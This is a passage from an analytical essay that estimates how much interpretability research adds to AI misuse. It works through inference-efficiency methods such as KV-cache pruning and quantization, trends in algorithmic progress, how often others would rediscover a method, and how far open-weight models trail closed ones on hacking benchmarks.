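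Such a broad definition makes *p* close to 1 for almost any compression method that treats some parts of a model differently from others. Even the 228 trial deletions would count as interpretability, because switching off a component and measuring the effect is a standard technique in the field.

A narrow definition counts only work whose main purpose is to explain how a model produces its behaviour. It includes the research on induction heads and retrieval heads but excludes the analyses by Dettmers and Men. It also includes newer work such as *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models*, which reports that a head's keys can often be reconstructed from those of a few other heads in the same layer, and traces how this redundancy develops during training. The researchers then used this redundancy to halve the KV cache, but average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage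 points, depending on the model.

The right definition depends on whose decision the estimate will inform. A safety researcher who withholds a paper on induction heads does not stop a quantization engineer from measuring activations, so the narrow definition is the useful one for that researcher or for a funder of interpretability research. The broad definition would suit a government considering restrictions on all research into model internals, because those restrictions would also cover the engineer.

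The values below use the narrow definition. They are rough judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured them.

| Method | *p* | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | 0.7 | Its designers built it to pass the induction test, but the associative recall test was older |
| Hybrids built on Mamba or its successors | 0.2 | Older gates offered another route to selection |
| DuoAttention | 0.6 | It relies on differences between heads, but finds them by training |
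| LLM.int8() | Below 0.05 | Efficiency researchers made the finding themselves |
| Layer removal | Below 0.05 | Trial and error would have worked |

### Has interpretability led to lasting improvements?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts argues that it is unfair to say interpretability has not led to improvements. His examples include H3, a related design called BASED, and a 2013 image classifier that its designers found using an interpretability method. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the 2023 post on whether to publish such research, commented on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that he knew of no such improvement that had lasted in state-of-the-art systems.

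H3 improved on earlier state space models, as Potts says, and Mamba soon overtook it, as Chan would have expected. Chan's reply does not mention Mamba, whose descendants are now used in large models that companies release for general use. Those models are the best candidates for a lasting advance that came partly from interpretability, though the case for them depends on how much of Mamba one attributes to a single test task. DuoAttention is a clearer example of interpretability's influence, but there is less evidence that leading models use it.

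LLM.int8() has lasted, but it supports Potts's view only if we define interpretability broadly, as Potts does. Potts also credits interpretability "in a broad sense" for better positional encodings, which represent the order of a transformer's tokens. The discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* lists positional encodings among the few designs that have lasted, but nobody there attributes them to interpretability.

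Chan's standard is also stricter than necessary for estimating misuse. Most malicious actors do not run state-of-the-art models on their own hardware, and a method that the leading companies ignore can still make a small open-weight model cheaper.

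## Measuring what the gain adds to methods already in use

Research papers rarely report *g*, the factor by which a method cuts an actor's total cost. They usually report how much the method shrinks one part of a model compared with leaving that part unchanged, which overstates the gain for an actor who already uses other cost-saving methods.

Suppose a method divides one part of the cost by *k*, and that part makes up a share *s* of the whole. Then:

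**g = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)**

In an extreme case from *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) replaced the last of Mistral 7B's 32 layers with a simpler calculation that has 34 times fewer parameters. That layer holds only 3% of the model's parameters, so the whole model shrank by a factor of 1.03.

### What newer models already save

The KV cache shows how quickly the baseline can move. Its size follows from a simple product:

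**cache in bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number**

The formula includes a factor of 2 because each head stores both a key and a value. *KVzap* (Jégou and Jeblick, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, applies the formula to the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model. That model has 80 layers and 64 heads, each head stores lists of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache would need 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 128,000 × 2 bytes, or 335 GB. The model's weights take only 130 GB at the same precision.

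Newer models need much less memory for the cache because their designers changed the architecture. In most of them, several attention heads share one set of keys and values. Jégou and Jeblick report that this sharing shrinks the cache by a factor of 4 in Llama 3, 12 in GLM 4.5 and 16 in the largest Qwen3 model. DeepSeek V2 instead stores a compressed version of the keys and values, which shrinks the cache by a factor of 4*H*/9, where *H* is the number of heads, or about 28 for a model with 64 heads.

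Hybrid designs also reduce the number of layers that keep a full cache. In some designs, certain layers attend only to the most recent tokens, which saves a factor of 2 in GPT-OSS-120B and 6 in Gemma 3. Others replace some layers with state space layers or similar components, which saves a factor of 4 in Kimi Linear and 8 in Jamba. Layers and heads are separate terms in the formula, so these savings multiply with those from sharing. A model with fourfold sharing and a sixfold saving on layers would need 14 GB, compared with 335 GB for the old Llama.

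The table shows what a pruning method that deletes two thirds of the cache would save on models of the old Llama's size.

| What the model already uses | Cache for 128,000 tokens | Saved by pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 335 GB | 224 GB |
| Fourfold sharing | 84 GB | 56 GB |
| Sixteenfold sharing | 21 GB | 14 GB |
| Sixteenfold sharing and 8-bit storage | 10.5 GB | 7 GB |

The method achieves threefold compression in every row, so a paper could report the same figure for all of them, but the saving in the last row is one thirty-second of the saving in the first.

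In January 2026, Jégou and Jeblick wrote that no widely adopted architecture reduced the number of tokens in the cache, which left that to pruning. But by June, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) had described an open-weight model that merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) added a 4-bit cache that several layers share. That autumn, vLLM (2026), a popular program for running open-weight models, began to support Mistral Large 4, which also shares its cache across layers, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a hybrid that can store its cache in 8 or 4 bits. A malicious actor gets these savings by downloading a newer model.

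### How KVzap prunes the cache

KVzap is a fast approximation of KVzip, an earlier method that makes the model repeat the text to identify which tokens to keep in its cache. If a head gives a token almost no attention during the repetition, KVzip deletes that token's key and value from the head's cache. This works well but is slow, since the model has to process an input about twice as long. KVzip also can't prune tokens the model generates, which matters for models that reason at length before answering.

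Jégou and Jeblick trained a small predictor for each layer to estimate KVzip's scores without the repetition. They ran a slightly improved version of KVzip on about 2,400 short texts and recorded the scores and the numbers that represented each token inside the model. The predictors learned to estimate the scores from those numbers. Their method, KVzap, deletes every key and value with a predicted score below a fixed threshold, except those of the latest 128 tokens. The predictors add at most 1.1% to a layer's computation.

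In tests on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, KVzap shrank the cache by an average factor of 2.7 to 3.5 with almost no loss of accuracy. The reduction depended on the text. On RULER, a test made of artificial, repetitive texts, KVzap removed 74% of Qwen3-8B's cache, and the model's score fell from 95.3 to 95.1. LongBench consists mostly of real documents, so it is a better guide to how much memory an attacker would save when processing stolen files. On that test, KVzap could remove only 57% to 66% of the three models' caches, a reduction by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9.

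All three models already share keys and values, so these savings come on top of a fourfold or eightfold reduction. That makes the comparison fairer than most. However, Jégou and Jeblick did not combine KVzap with quantization or test it on models with sparse attention, which read only the most relevant part of the cache at each step.

On RULER's 4,000-token texts, KVzap also beat 15 other pruning methods, including DuoAttention, which came from research on retrieval heads. KVzap would probably exist without that research, because its design is based on KVzip and another method that learns what to delete. Someone who can use KVzap therefore gains little or nothing from DuoAttention.

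### From deleted entries to working software

KVzap's compression figures measure how many entries were deleted. Jégou and Jeblick did not test whether the deletions made the models faster or freed memory on a graphics processor, and they warned that achieving these gains takes careful engineering. They also noted that NVIDIA's research library contained more than 20 pruning methods, while the major inference engines they named (vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM) contained none. Companies use these engines to serve models to many users.

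One obstacle is how engines manage memory. They divide the cache into blocks of several tokens, and a block stays occupied if a pruning method keeps even one of its tokens. Methods such as KVzap and DuoAttention have a further problem because they keep different tokens for different heads. According to an apparently automated answer in *Sparse attention (e.g., H2O)*, a thread on vLLM's forum, all the heads in a layer share the same blocks, and changing this would require a redesign.

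This has partly changed since January. NVIDIA's *Sparse Attention in TensorRT LLM* explains that the engine now supports a pruning method called RocketKV. After the model reads the prompt, RocketKV permanently deletes all but a set number of tokens from each head's cache. It then reads only the most relevant remaining tokens as the model writes.

RocketKV also shows that a method's practical gain can be much smaller than its headline figure. *RocketKV* reports compression of up to 400 times and a speedup of up to 3.7 times, but a reduction in peak memory of only 32.6%, a factor of about 1.5. When NVIDIA ran RocketKV inside TensorRT-LLM, each processor could produce 1.05 to 2.51 times as many tokens per second. The smallest gain was for a 70-billion-parameter model with prompts of 8,000 tokens, and the largest was for Qwen3-8B with prompts of 32,000. Accuracy on LongBench fell by 0.6 to 1.8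 points.

Those figures are for a processor handling many requests at once, but a lone attacker may send only a few. For that case, NVIDIA warns in the text that RocketKV can be slightly slower, but lists speedups of 1.5 to 3.4 times in the accompanying table. RocketKV is also supported mainly on NVIDIA's Hopper chips and their successors, so an attacker with an older graphics card may get no benefit.

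Developers have made less progress with pruning in the other two engines. *vToken* (2026) describes a software layer for vLLM that moves the remaining tokens together so that whole blocks become free. It raised throughput by up to 1.37 times compared with deleting the same tokens without moving the rest. *HiSparse* describes a rival approach, adopted by SGLang, that keeps the complete cache in the computer's main memory and copies only the parts it needs to the graphics processor. Peak throughput on long texts rose by up to 4.7 times, and the model's output did not change because nothing was deleted. An actor who can use this approach has less need for pruning.

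A skilled programmer doesn't have to wait for the major engines to support a method. With the free package *Production-speed compact Dynamic Memory Sparsification (DMS) for KV cache compression*, Qwen3-8B ran 2.06 times as fast as it did in vLLM with a 16-bit cache and used 6.35 times less cache memory, according to its developer. But the developer has tested only two specially trained models, so an actor who wants to use another would first have to train it.

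### When savings overlap

Two methods may remove the same waste, or one may make the other slower. TurboQuant, a way of storing the KV cache in 3 or 4 bits, overlaps with the 8-bit storage that vLLM already offered. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques, compares the two on four models. The most practical version of TurboQuant fits up to 3.4 times as much text into memory as a 16-bit cache. 8-bit storage already fits twice as much, so this version adds a factor of 1.7 at most.

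TurboQuant also slows the model down, a problem that 8-bit storage avoids. The software has to convert TurboQuant's numbers back to 16 bits before using them, and throughput fell to between 66% and 80% of the uncompressed level. The two versions with the fewest bits lost up to 20 points on difficult reasoning tests. An actor who pays by the hour and has memory to spare would lose money by switching, although the extra capacity could help someone whose model barely fits.

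Even 8-bit storage can slow a model down when combined with a method that already keeps the cache small. Some layers in GPT-OSS attend to only the last 128 tokens, so they have little cache to compress, and converting the numbers takes more time than the compression saves. vLLM therefore added an option to keep the cache for such layers at 16 bits.

Existing methods can also make a new one *more* valuable. For example, a pruning method might cut the cache to a third of its size for the attacker who gives Qwen3 8B 32,768 tokens of stolen code.

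| What the attacker already uses | Memory without pruning | Memory with pruning | *g* for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights and cache | 19.4 GiB | 16.4 GiB | 1.18 |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit cache | 8.2 GiB | 5.2 GiB | 1.57 |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache | 6.0 GiB | 4.5 GiB | 1.34 |

Compressing the weights makes the cache a larger share of what remains, so pruning matters more. Compressing the cache has the opposite effect. For the fraudster who works with 2,000 tokens at a time, *g* is only about 1.05 even with 4-bit weights.

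### Savings that reduce quality

An efficiency gain reduces the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a method makes the model worse, part of the saving comes from the drop in performance, not from greater efficiency.

Salfati's experiments with early exit, published in April 2026, show how large that part can be. Some words are easy to predict, so a model might not need all its layers for them. Salfati attached small prediction units after three of Mistral 7B's intermediate layers. If a unit predicted the next token with enough confidence, the model used that prediction and skipped the remaining layers.

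With a confidence requirement of 95%, early exit saved 6.4% of the model's computation and raised its perplexity from 11.3 to 15.6. With a requirement of 50%, it saved 26.9% but raised perplexity to 47.1. If we ignore the higher perplexity, these savings correspond to *g* values of 1.07 and 1.37. An actor willing to accept such poor predictions could probably get them with less computation from a smaller model, in which case early exit adds nothing.

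These results show the weakness of an improvised version of early exit. Salfati trained the units on only about 8,000 tokens, and they were often confident when they were wrong. In a larger experiment with 866,000 tokens and three models, the units agreed with the full model on 35% to 53% of tokens, up from about 30% for the earliest unit in the first experiment. Models trained from the start to use an efficiency method may do better still. In *A Self-Pruning Transformer*, Wertheimer, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to mark its own cache entries for deletion. The model shrank its cache tenfold and scored better than comparable models with a full cache. However, an actor can't add this design to a model that someone else has already trained.

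### What research on training efficiency adds

The most thorough evidence on how savings combine comes from training. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify the innovations responsible.

Researchers trained a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more computation it took to reach the same prediction error. Most components made little difference. A newer way of representing the order of tokens reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and changes in the learning-rate schedule by less than 1.05. Changing where each layer rescales its numbers gave the largest single gain, a factor of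 1.87.

They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the leading kind of language model before transformers. They multiplied the separate gains to predict that the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9. For the innovations made since the first transformers in 2017, the predicted figure was 3.55 and the measured figure was 1.33. Reading the training curves in a different way gave 5.9 and 2.7, also below the predictions.

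Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. The drop in the car's performance after the swap would then exaggerate how much the modern engine contributed. Papers that remove one component from a finished system to show its value may exaggerate that value in the same way.

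Most of the historical gain appeared only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes and found that the avoidable part of the prediction error fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for transformers and *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs, where *C* is the amount of computation. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation therefore roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between model size and training data. Together these account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

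The total is very uncertain because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can move the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, and a less careful extrapolation widens the range further. Under all these variations, the two large changes still account for most of the progress.

A small actor who trains models from scratch has therefore gained much less from better algorithms than a large company has. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the period may be about 20 times, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. Actors who download a model benefit from whatever its developer gained by training at scale, so the finding is no reason to worry less about them.

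Gundlach and colleagues also show how much a measured efficiency gain depends on the baseline. They considered a series of increasingly large transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

The study's numbers may not carry over to inference, which it leaves out. It counts arithmetic operations in training, so it misses methods that save time or memory without changing that count. Scale is also different in inference. For a cache method, it depends on the length of the texts and the number of simultaneous requests, and even a small actor may work with long texts. In NVIDIA's tests of RocketKV on Llama 3.1 8B, the gain in throughput rose from 1.40 to 2.26 when the prompts and replies became four times as long. The practical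 lesson for inference is to measure methods in combination, since multiplying their separate gains can greatly overstate the total.

### A procedure for setting *g*

1. **Describe the task.** Specify the model, the length of the texts, the number of simultaneous requests, the hardware and the quality of output that the actor needs.
2. **Find the best baseline.** Look for the cheapest combination of existing models and tools that reaches that quality on that hardware, leaving out the new method and anything else that depends on the same finding.
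3. **Add the method and measure the whole cost.** If nobody has measured it, use *g* = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*), with *s* taken from the baseline in step 2. The result will usually be too high, because the formula ignores the time that the method itself takes.
4. **Restore the quality.** Include the cost of extra attempts, or of a better model, to make up for anything the method loses.
5. **Add the engineering effort.** Spread the cost of getting the method to work over the period in which the actor will use it.

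Suppose an attacker would spend $10,000 on rented processors to search stolen code for flaws. A new method cuts the bill to $7,000 but finds 5% fewer flaws, so finding the same number costs about $7,370. The attacker also pays a programmer $1,000 to make the method work, which brings the total to $8,370. *g* is then about 1.2, even if the published figure was threefold compression.

An attacker whose bill is only $2,000 would instead pay about $1,470 for processors and the same $1,000 for the programmer, or about $2,470 in total. That attacker has no reason to adopt the method and should not count towards *a*, the share of actors who do. If a popular program later includes the method, neither attacker has to pay the programmer, and *g* rises to about 1.36 for both.

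## Estimating how soon others would have found the method

People who think interpretability adds little to misuse usually believe that the lead time *L* is short, because efficiency researchers would soon have found the same method. To estimate *L*, analysts can look for other teams that found the method at about the same time, ask experts, or compare the efficiency gain with how quickly costs were already falling.

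### Why others would probably find it

A company that serves a model to millions of users saves money on every reply when it cuts the cost of inference, so it can afford to have engineers looking for savings year-round. AI companies also employ far more people than the field of interpretability does, and they are growing quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. Lead times don't shrink in proportion to staff growth, because people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. But where several teams are already doing the same work, losing one delays the result very little.

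Engineers also don't need to know why a method works. Tadepalli writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that software progress comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Attention sinks are a good example. Transformers give the first few tokens of a text a lot of attention even when those tokens mean little. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the researchers who named this effect were trying to run models efficiently on endless streams of text. They found that a cache of only the most recent tokens works until the opening tokens drop out, and then perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that keeping one or two opening tokens did not fully solve the problem, but keeping four did.

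A year later, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) noted that engineers were already using attention sinks in caching and quantization before anyone understood them deeply.

The LessWrong post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a more general version of this view, in which people working on a machine-learning problem quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The opposite view is that there are a great many possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find. The post's author favours the first view but admits having no experience training language models.

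### Weak points in the argument

Trial and error works only if engineers run the right test. When Wu and colleagues switched off a model's retrieval heads, it still wrote fluently. An engineer who measured only fluency would have concluded that those heads would work with a short cache, and the damage would have shown up later, when users asked about a fact from deep in a long document. Knowing what the heads do gives engineers a reason to test recall before compressing the cache. They could have learned this from users' complaints, but probably more slowly.

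Testing one component at a time can also mislead. If two heads can stand in for each other, deleting either one alone does no harm, so both look useless. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and more than 500,000 pairs, too many to test one by one. Training can adjust all the heads at once, as DuoAttention does, but somebody first has to suspect that the heads differ in a useful way.

Strong incentives don't guarantee quick discovery either. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. The rule favoured models that were too large. The correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, came only in 2022, though every large developer would have benefited from finding it sooner. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the delay occurred because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because exposing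 it took many expensive runs.

A delay of that length matters for misuse, so it isn't enough to know that others would have found the method eventually. If a method adds $1 million of harm a year, a lead of one month adds about $83,000 and a lead of two years adds $2 million.

Commercial incentives may also be weakest for the methods that small actors need, such as ways for a fraudster to fit a model onto one old graphics card. Companies with data centres full of new processors gain most from serving thousands of users at once. Volunteers write much of the software for fitting models onto small hardware, and they have less time and money than companies to search for new methods.

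### Near-simultaneous discoveries

If two teams find the same thing independently within weeks, neither could have had a long lead over the other. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, among them Newton's and Leibniz's calculus. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, argued that this is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because other scientists dropped their own work when they saw the result in print. Bikard (2020), in *Idea Twins*, looked for paired discoveries systematically by finding papers that later scientists habitually cite side by side.

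Efficiency research has several candidates:

- **Attention sinks.** *LM-Infinite* appeared in August 2023, a month before the paper that named the sinks. Its method also keeps the opening and most recent tokens. Both teams wanted models to handle longer texts.
- **Cache pruning.** *Scissorhands* (May 2023) and *H2O* (June 2023) both delete the cache entries of tokens that have received little attention. Two of the researchers behind *H2O* also worked on attention sinks, so these projects were not all independent of each other.
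- **Activation outliers.** *BERT Busters* (May 2021), an analysis of the older language model BERT, found that removing a tiny number of unusually large parameters badly damaged it. In September 2021, quantization researchers at the chip company Qualcomm described outliers in the activations of similar models. Four months is long enough for the second team to have read the first team's paper, so the dates alone don't establish independence.

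These cases suggest lead times of one to four months, but they are a poor guide to retrieval heads. Three months before DuoAttention appeared, RazorAttention (July 2024) had already given retrieval heads a full cache and other heads a reduced one, so DuoAttention had little or no lead. But both papers came after Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads in April 2024. The dates therefore show how quickly engineers used the finding once it was public, not how long they would have taken without it.

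Averaging the gaps between paired papers also makes lead times look too short, because it leaves out every method that nobody else found. Suppose an analyst studies ten methods. For four of them, another team independently published the same idea after an average of one month. For the other six, no such paper appeared within two months, and by then everyone in the field had read the original. The average gap is one month, but the analyst has observed 4 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 16 months of waiting and four rediscoveries, or one every four months. If the chance of rediscovery stays constant, the expected lead time is four months. It could be much longer if some of the six needed an insight that nobody else was close to.

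Publication dates also don't reflect discoveries that companies keep secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, without most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Efficiency researchers may therefore know about a method well before anyone publishes it. But a malicious actor who runs an open-weight model can't use a method that is still secret, so the lead time for that actor runs until somebody else releases it.

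Past gaps may overstate future ones because research is getting faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. If everyone's research sped up that much, a four-month gap would shrink to two months. The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

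### Asking experts

Experts can consider things that publication dates leave out, such as which ideas engineers were already discussing. The question they are asked has to be precise, for example, "If nobody had studied attention heads to explain what they do, how likely is it that a free method with the same saving would have existed within 6, 12, 24 and 48 months?" A vaguer question like "Would someone have found this anyway?" encourages them to say yes.

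Suppose the averaged answers are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%. The median lead time is about 8 months, but the formula for added harm uses the mean, which is about 11 months if the dates are spread evenly within each interval. The mean is higher because of the unlikely long delays. If the last 10% of the probability stretched to ten years instead of four, the median would stay the same and the mean would rise to almost 15 months. Analysts who ask only for a "most likely" date will miss the effect of these delays.

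People who already know a result tend to think it was easier to predict than it was, which shortens their estimates of how soon others would have found it. Interpretability researchers may want to believe that their work matters, which would lengthen their estimates, or that it does no harm, which would shorten them. Engineers at AI companies know the most about unpublished methods but usually can't discuss them. A partial remedy is to describe the problem, without the finding, to engineers who haven't read the paper and see how many propose something similar.

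Even well-informed people are unsure of such estimates. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho gives a best guess for the yearly rate of software progress but warns that it might change "depending on the day and what I had for breakfast that morning". Experts can also disagree about what caused the same event. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, arguing that Anthropic would also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. Judging how much of a method depended on one earlier finding is the same kind of problem, usually with less data.

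### How fast costs fall anyway

Costs would have kept falling without any particular finding, and the speed of that fall is a third way to judge how much the finding mattered. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured this speed for inference. They used old copies of a price-comparison website to collect the lowest available prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. This matters because newer models often cost less per token but write many more tokens before answering.

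Their main benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). For each one they fitted this equation:

**log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time**

The logit of a score *y* is ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score. If time is in years and the logarithm is natural, the price falls by a factor of *e*^(−β₂) every year.

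They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7 on AIME, which they summarise as roughly 5 to 10. The figure for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but it rests on only 13 data points, and its confidence interval is wide enough to include no change in price.

Part of the fall in price came from competition and better chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can host, so no company can charge much more than they cost to run. On GPQA-Diamond, their price fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Hardware costs for the same performance fell by about 30% a year, so dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of better chips leaves a factor of 3.2, compared with 3.3 for AIME. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in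 November 2026, gives a more recent figure of 49% for the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, which would change the GPQA-Diamond result only slightly, to 3.1.

They call the remaining factor of about 3 algorithmic progress, though it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. It depends heavily on which models they count. Across all open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, the adjusted factor was 0.85, so the cost of a given score rose slightly, although the uncertainty is large enough to allow a modest fall. The factor of 3 therefore describes an actor who keeps switching to the best-value model, and someone who chooses models carelessly may have gained much less.

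The rate also varied with difficulty. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. But the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once because a better model may need much more inference. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the cost of staying at the frontier rises tenfold. Falling prices therefore help a fraudster who needs only last year's capabilities, but an attacker who always needs the best model has to pay more each year.

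### Other estimates of the trend

Tadepalli pooled four estimates in October 2026 to study whether AI research could speed itself up. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the GPQA-Diamond figure from Gundlach and colleagues and split the other half equally among a study of language-model training (a yearly factor of about 2.7), a study of image classifiers (about 2.5), and the scale-independent part of the gain in the earlier training experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (about 1.1).

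Most of the higher estimates concern training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined about 40 benchmarks into a single capability score and estimated how much less training computation a given score required each year. Ho's later guess for Epoch AI was higher because it was meant to include the later stages of training, such as training models to reason. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It tracks the least computation anyone had used to train a model of a given capability.

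| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference on GPQA-Diamond, after removing hardware gains | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference, pooled with training | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training | 6 | Not given here |
| Epoch AI | Training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| MIRI | Training | 60 | 16 if one takes the median across capability levels |

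Epoch AI explains why such figures are uncertain. Published estimates for the first stage of training range from 1.1 to 300 a year. MIRI's method fits a line through the models trained with the least compute at each capability level. This method often relies on a handful of models and has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000 a year. Developers have better information about their own models, but Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they rarely share data even on how well those models predict text.

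The inference estimates are the relevant ones for most malicious actors, though progress in training also lets developers release small models that can do what only large models could do before.

### What a fast trend implies for one finding

When misuse depends on reaching a capability, the earlier formula says a method brings the date forward by at most ln *g* ÷ ln *r* years, and these rates can serve as *r*. The table applies the formula to a modest saving and a large one.

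| Yearly fall in cost | Time gained if *g* = 1.2 | Time gained if *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.1 months | 15.7 months |
| 3 times | 2.0 months | 7.6 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 month | 3.6 months |
| 31 times | 0.6 months | 2.4 months |

If an actor already owns the hardware, the estimate should use a rate that excludes hardware gains, such as 3. If the actor rents processors, the faster rate of 4.6 is more suitable because the actor also benefits from cheaper chips.

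For misuse whose harm grows with use, rapidly falling costs shorten the period of extra harm only if newer methods replace the one in the finding. If the savings combine fully, the actor keeps the whole advantage until somebody else finds the method, however fast other costs fall. In practice, savings often overlap, so the method's *g* moves towards 1 as newer models remove the same waste, perhaps before anyone else finds the method.

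Rapidly falling costs are much weaker evidence that efficiency researchers would have found a particular method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the threefold yearly fall in inference costs but attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. The small models improve as the largest models do. If that is right, costs could keep falling quickly with nobody close to discovering how to treat retrieval heads differently from other heads. An analyst can still use *r* to calculate how soon an actor could afford a capability, but needs other evidence to estimate *L*.

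The trend also cannot show that interpretability contributed nothing, because the measured rate already includes any contribution it made. Suppose costs fall threefold a year and interpretability supplies a tenth of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Without it, costs would fall by a factor of 3^0.9, or about 2.7, a year. The existing data cannot distinguish those two rates, given that Tadepalli's range runs from 1.5 to 7.5. After five years, however, models would cost about 1.7 times as much to run without interpretability's contribution.

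## Establishing what malicious actors can already run

A cheaper way to run models adds to misuse only if it improves on what malicious actors already have. In late 2026, anyone can download an open-weight model that scores close to the best commercial ones, compress it with free software and run it where no company can monitor its use. However, the strongest of these models need far more memory than a home computer has, and many malicious actors use other people's computers instead of their own.

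### How far open-weight models lag behind

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis of 2023 to 2025.

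This test is generous because the researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they required it to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best models. The unreleased models matter less here, since most malicious actors can't use them.

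The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open-weight model for hacking was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in July. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

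CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

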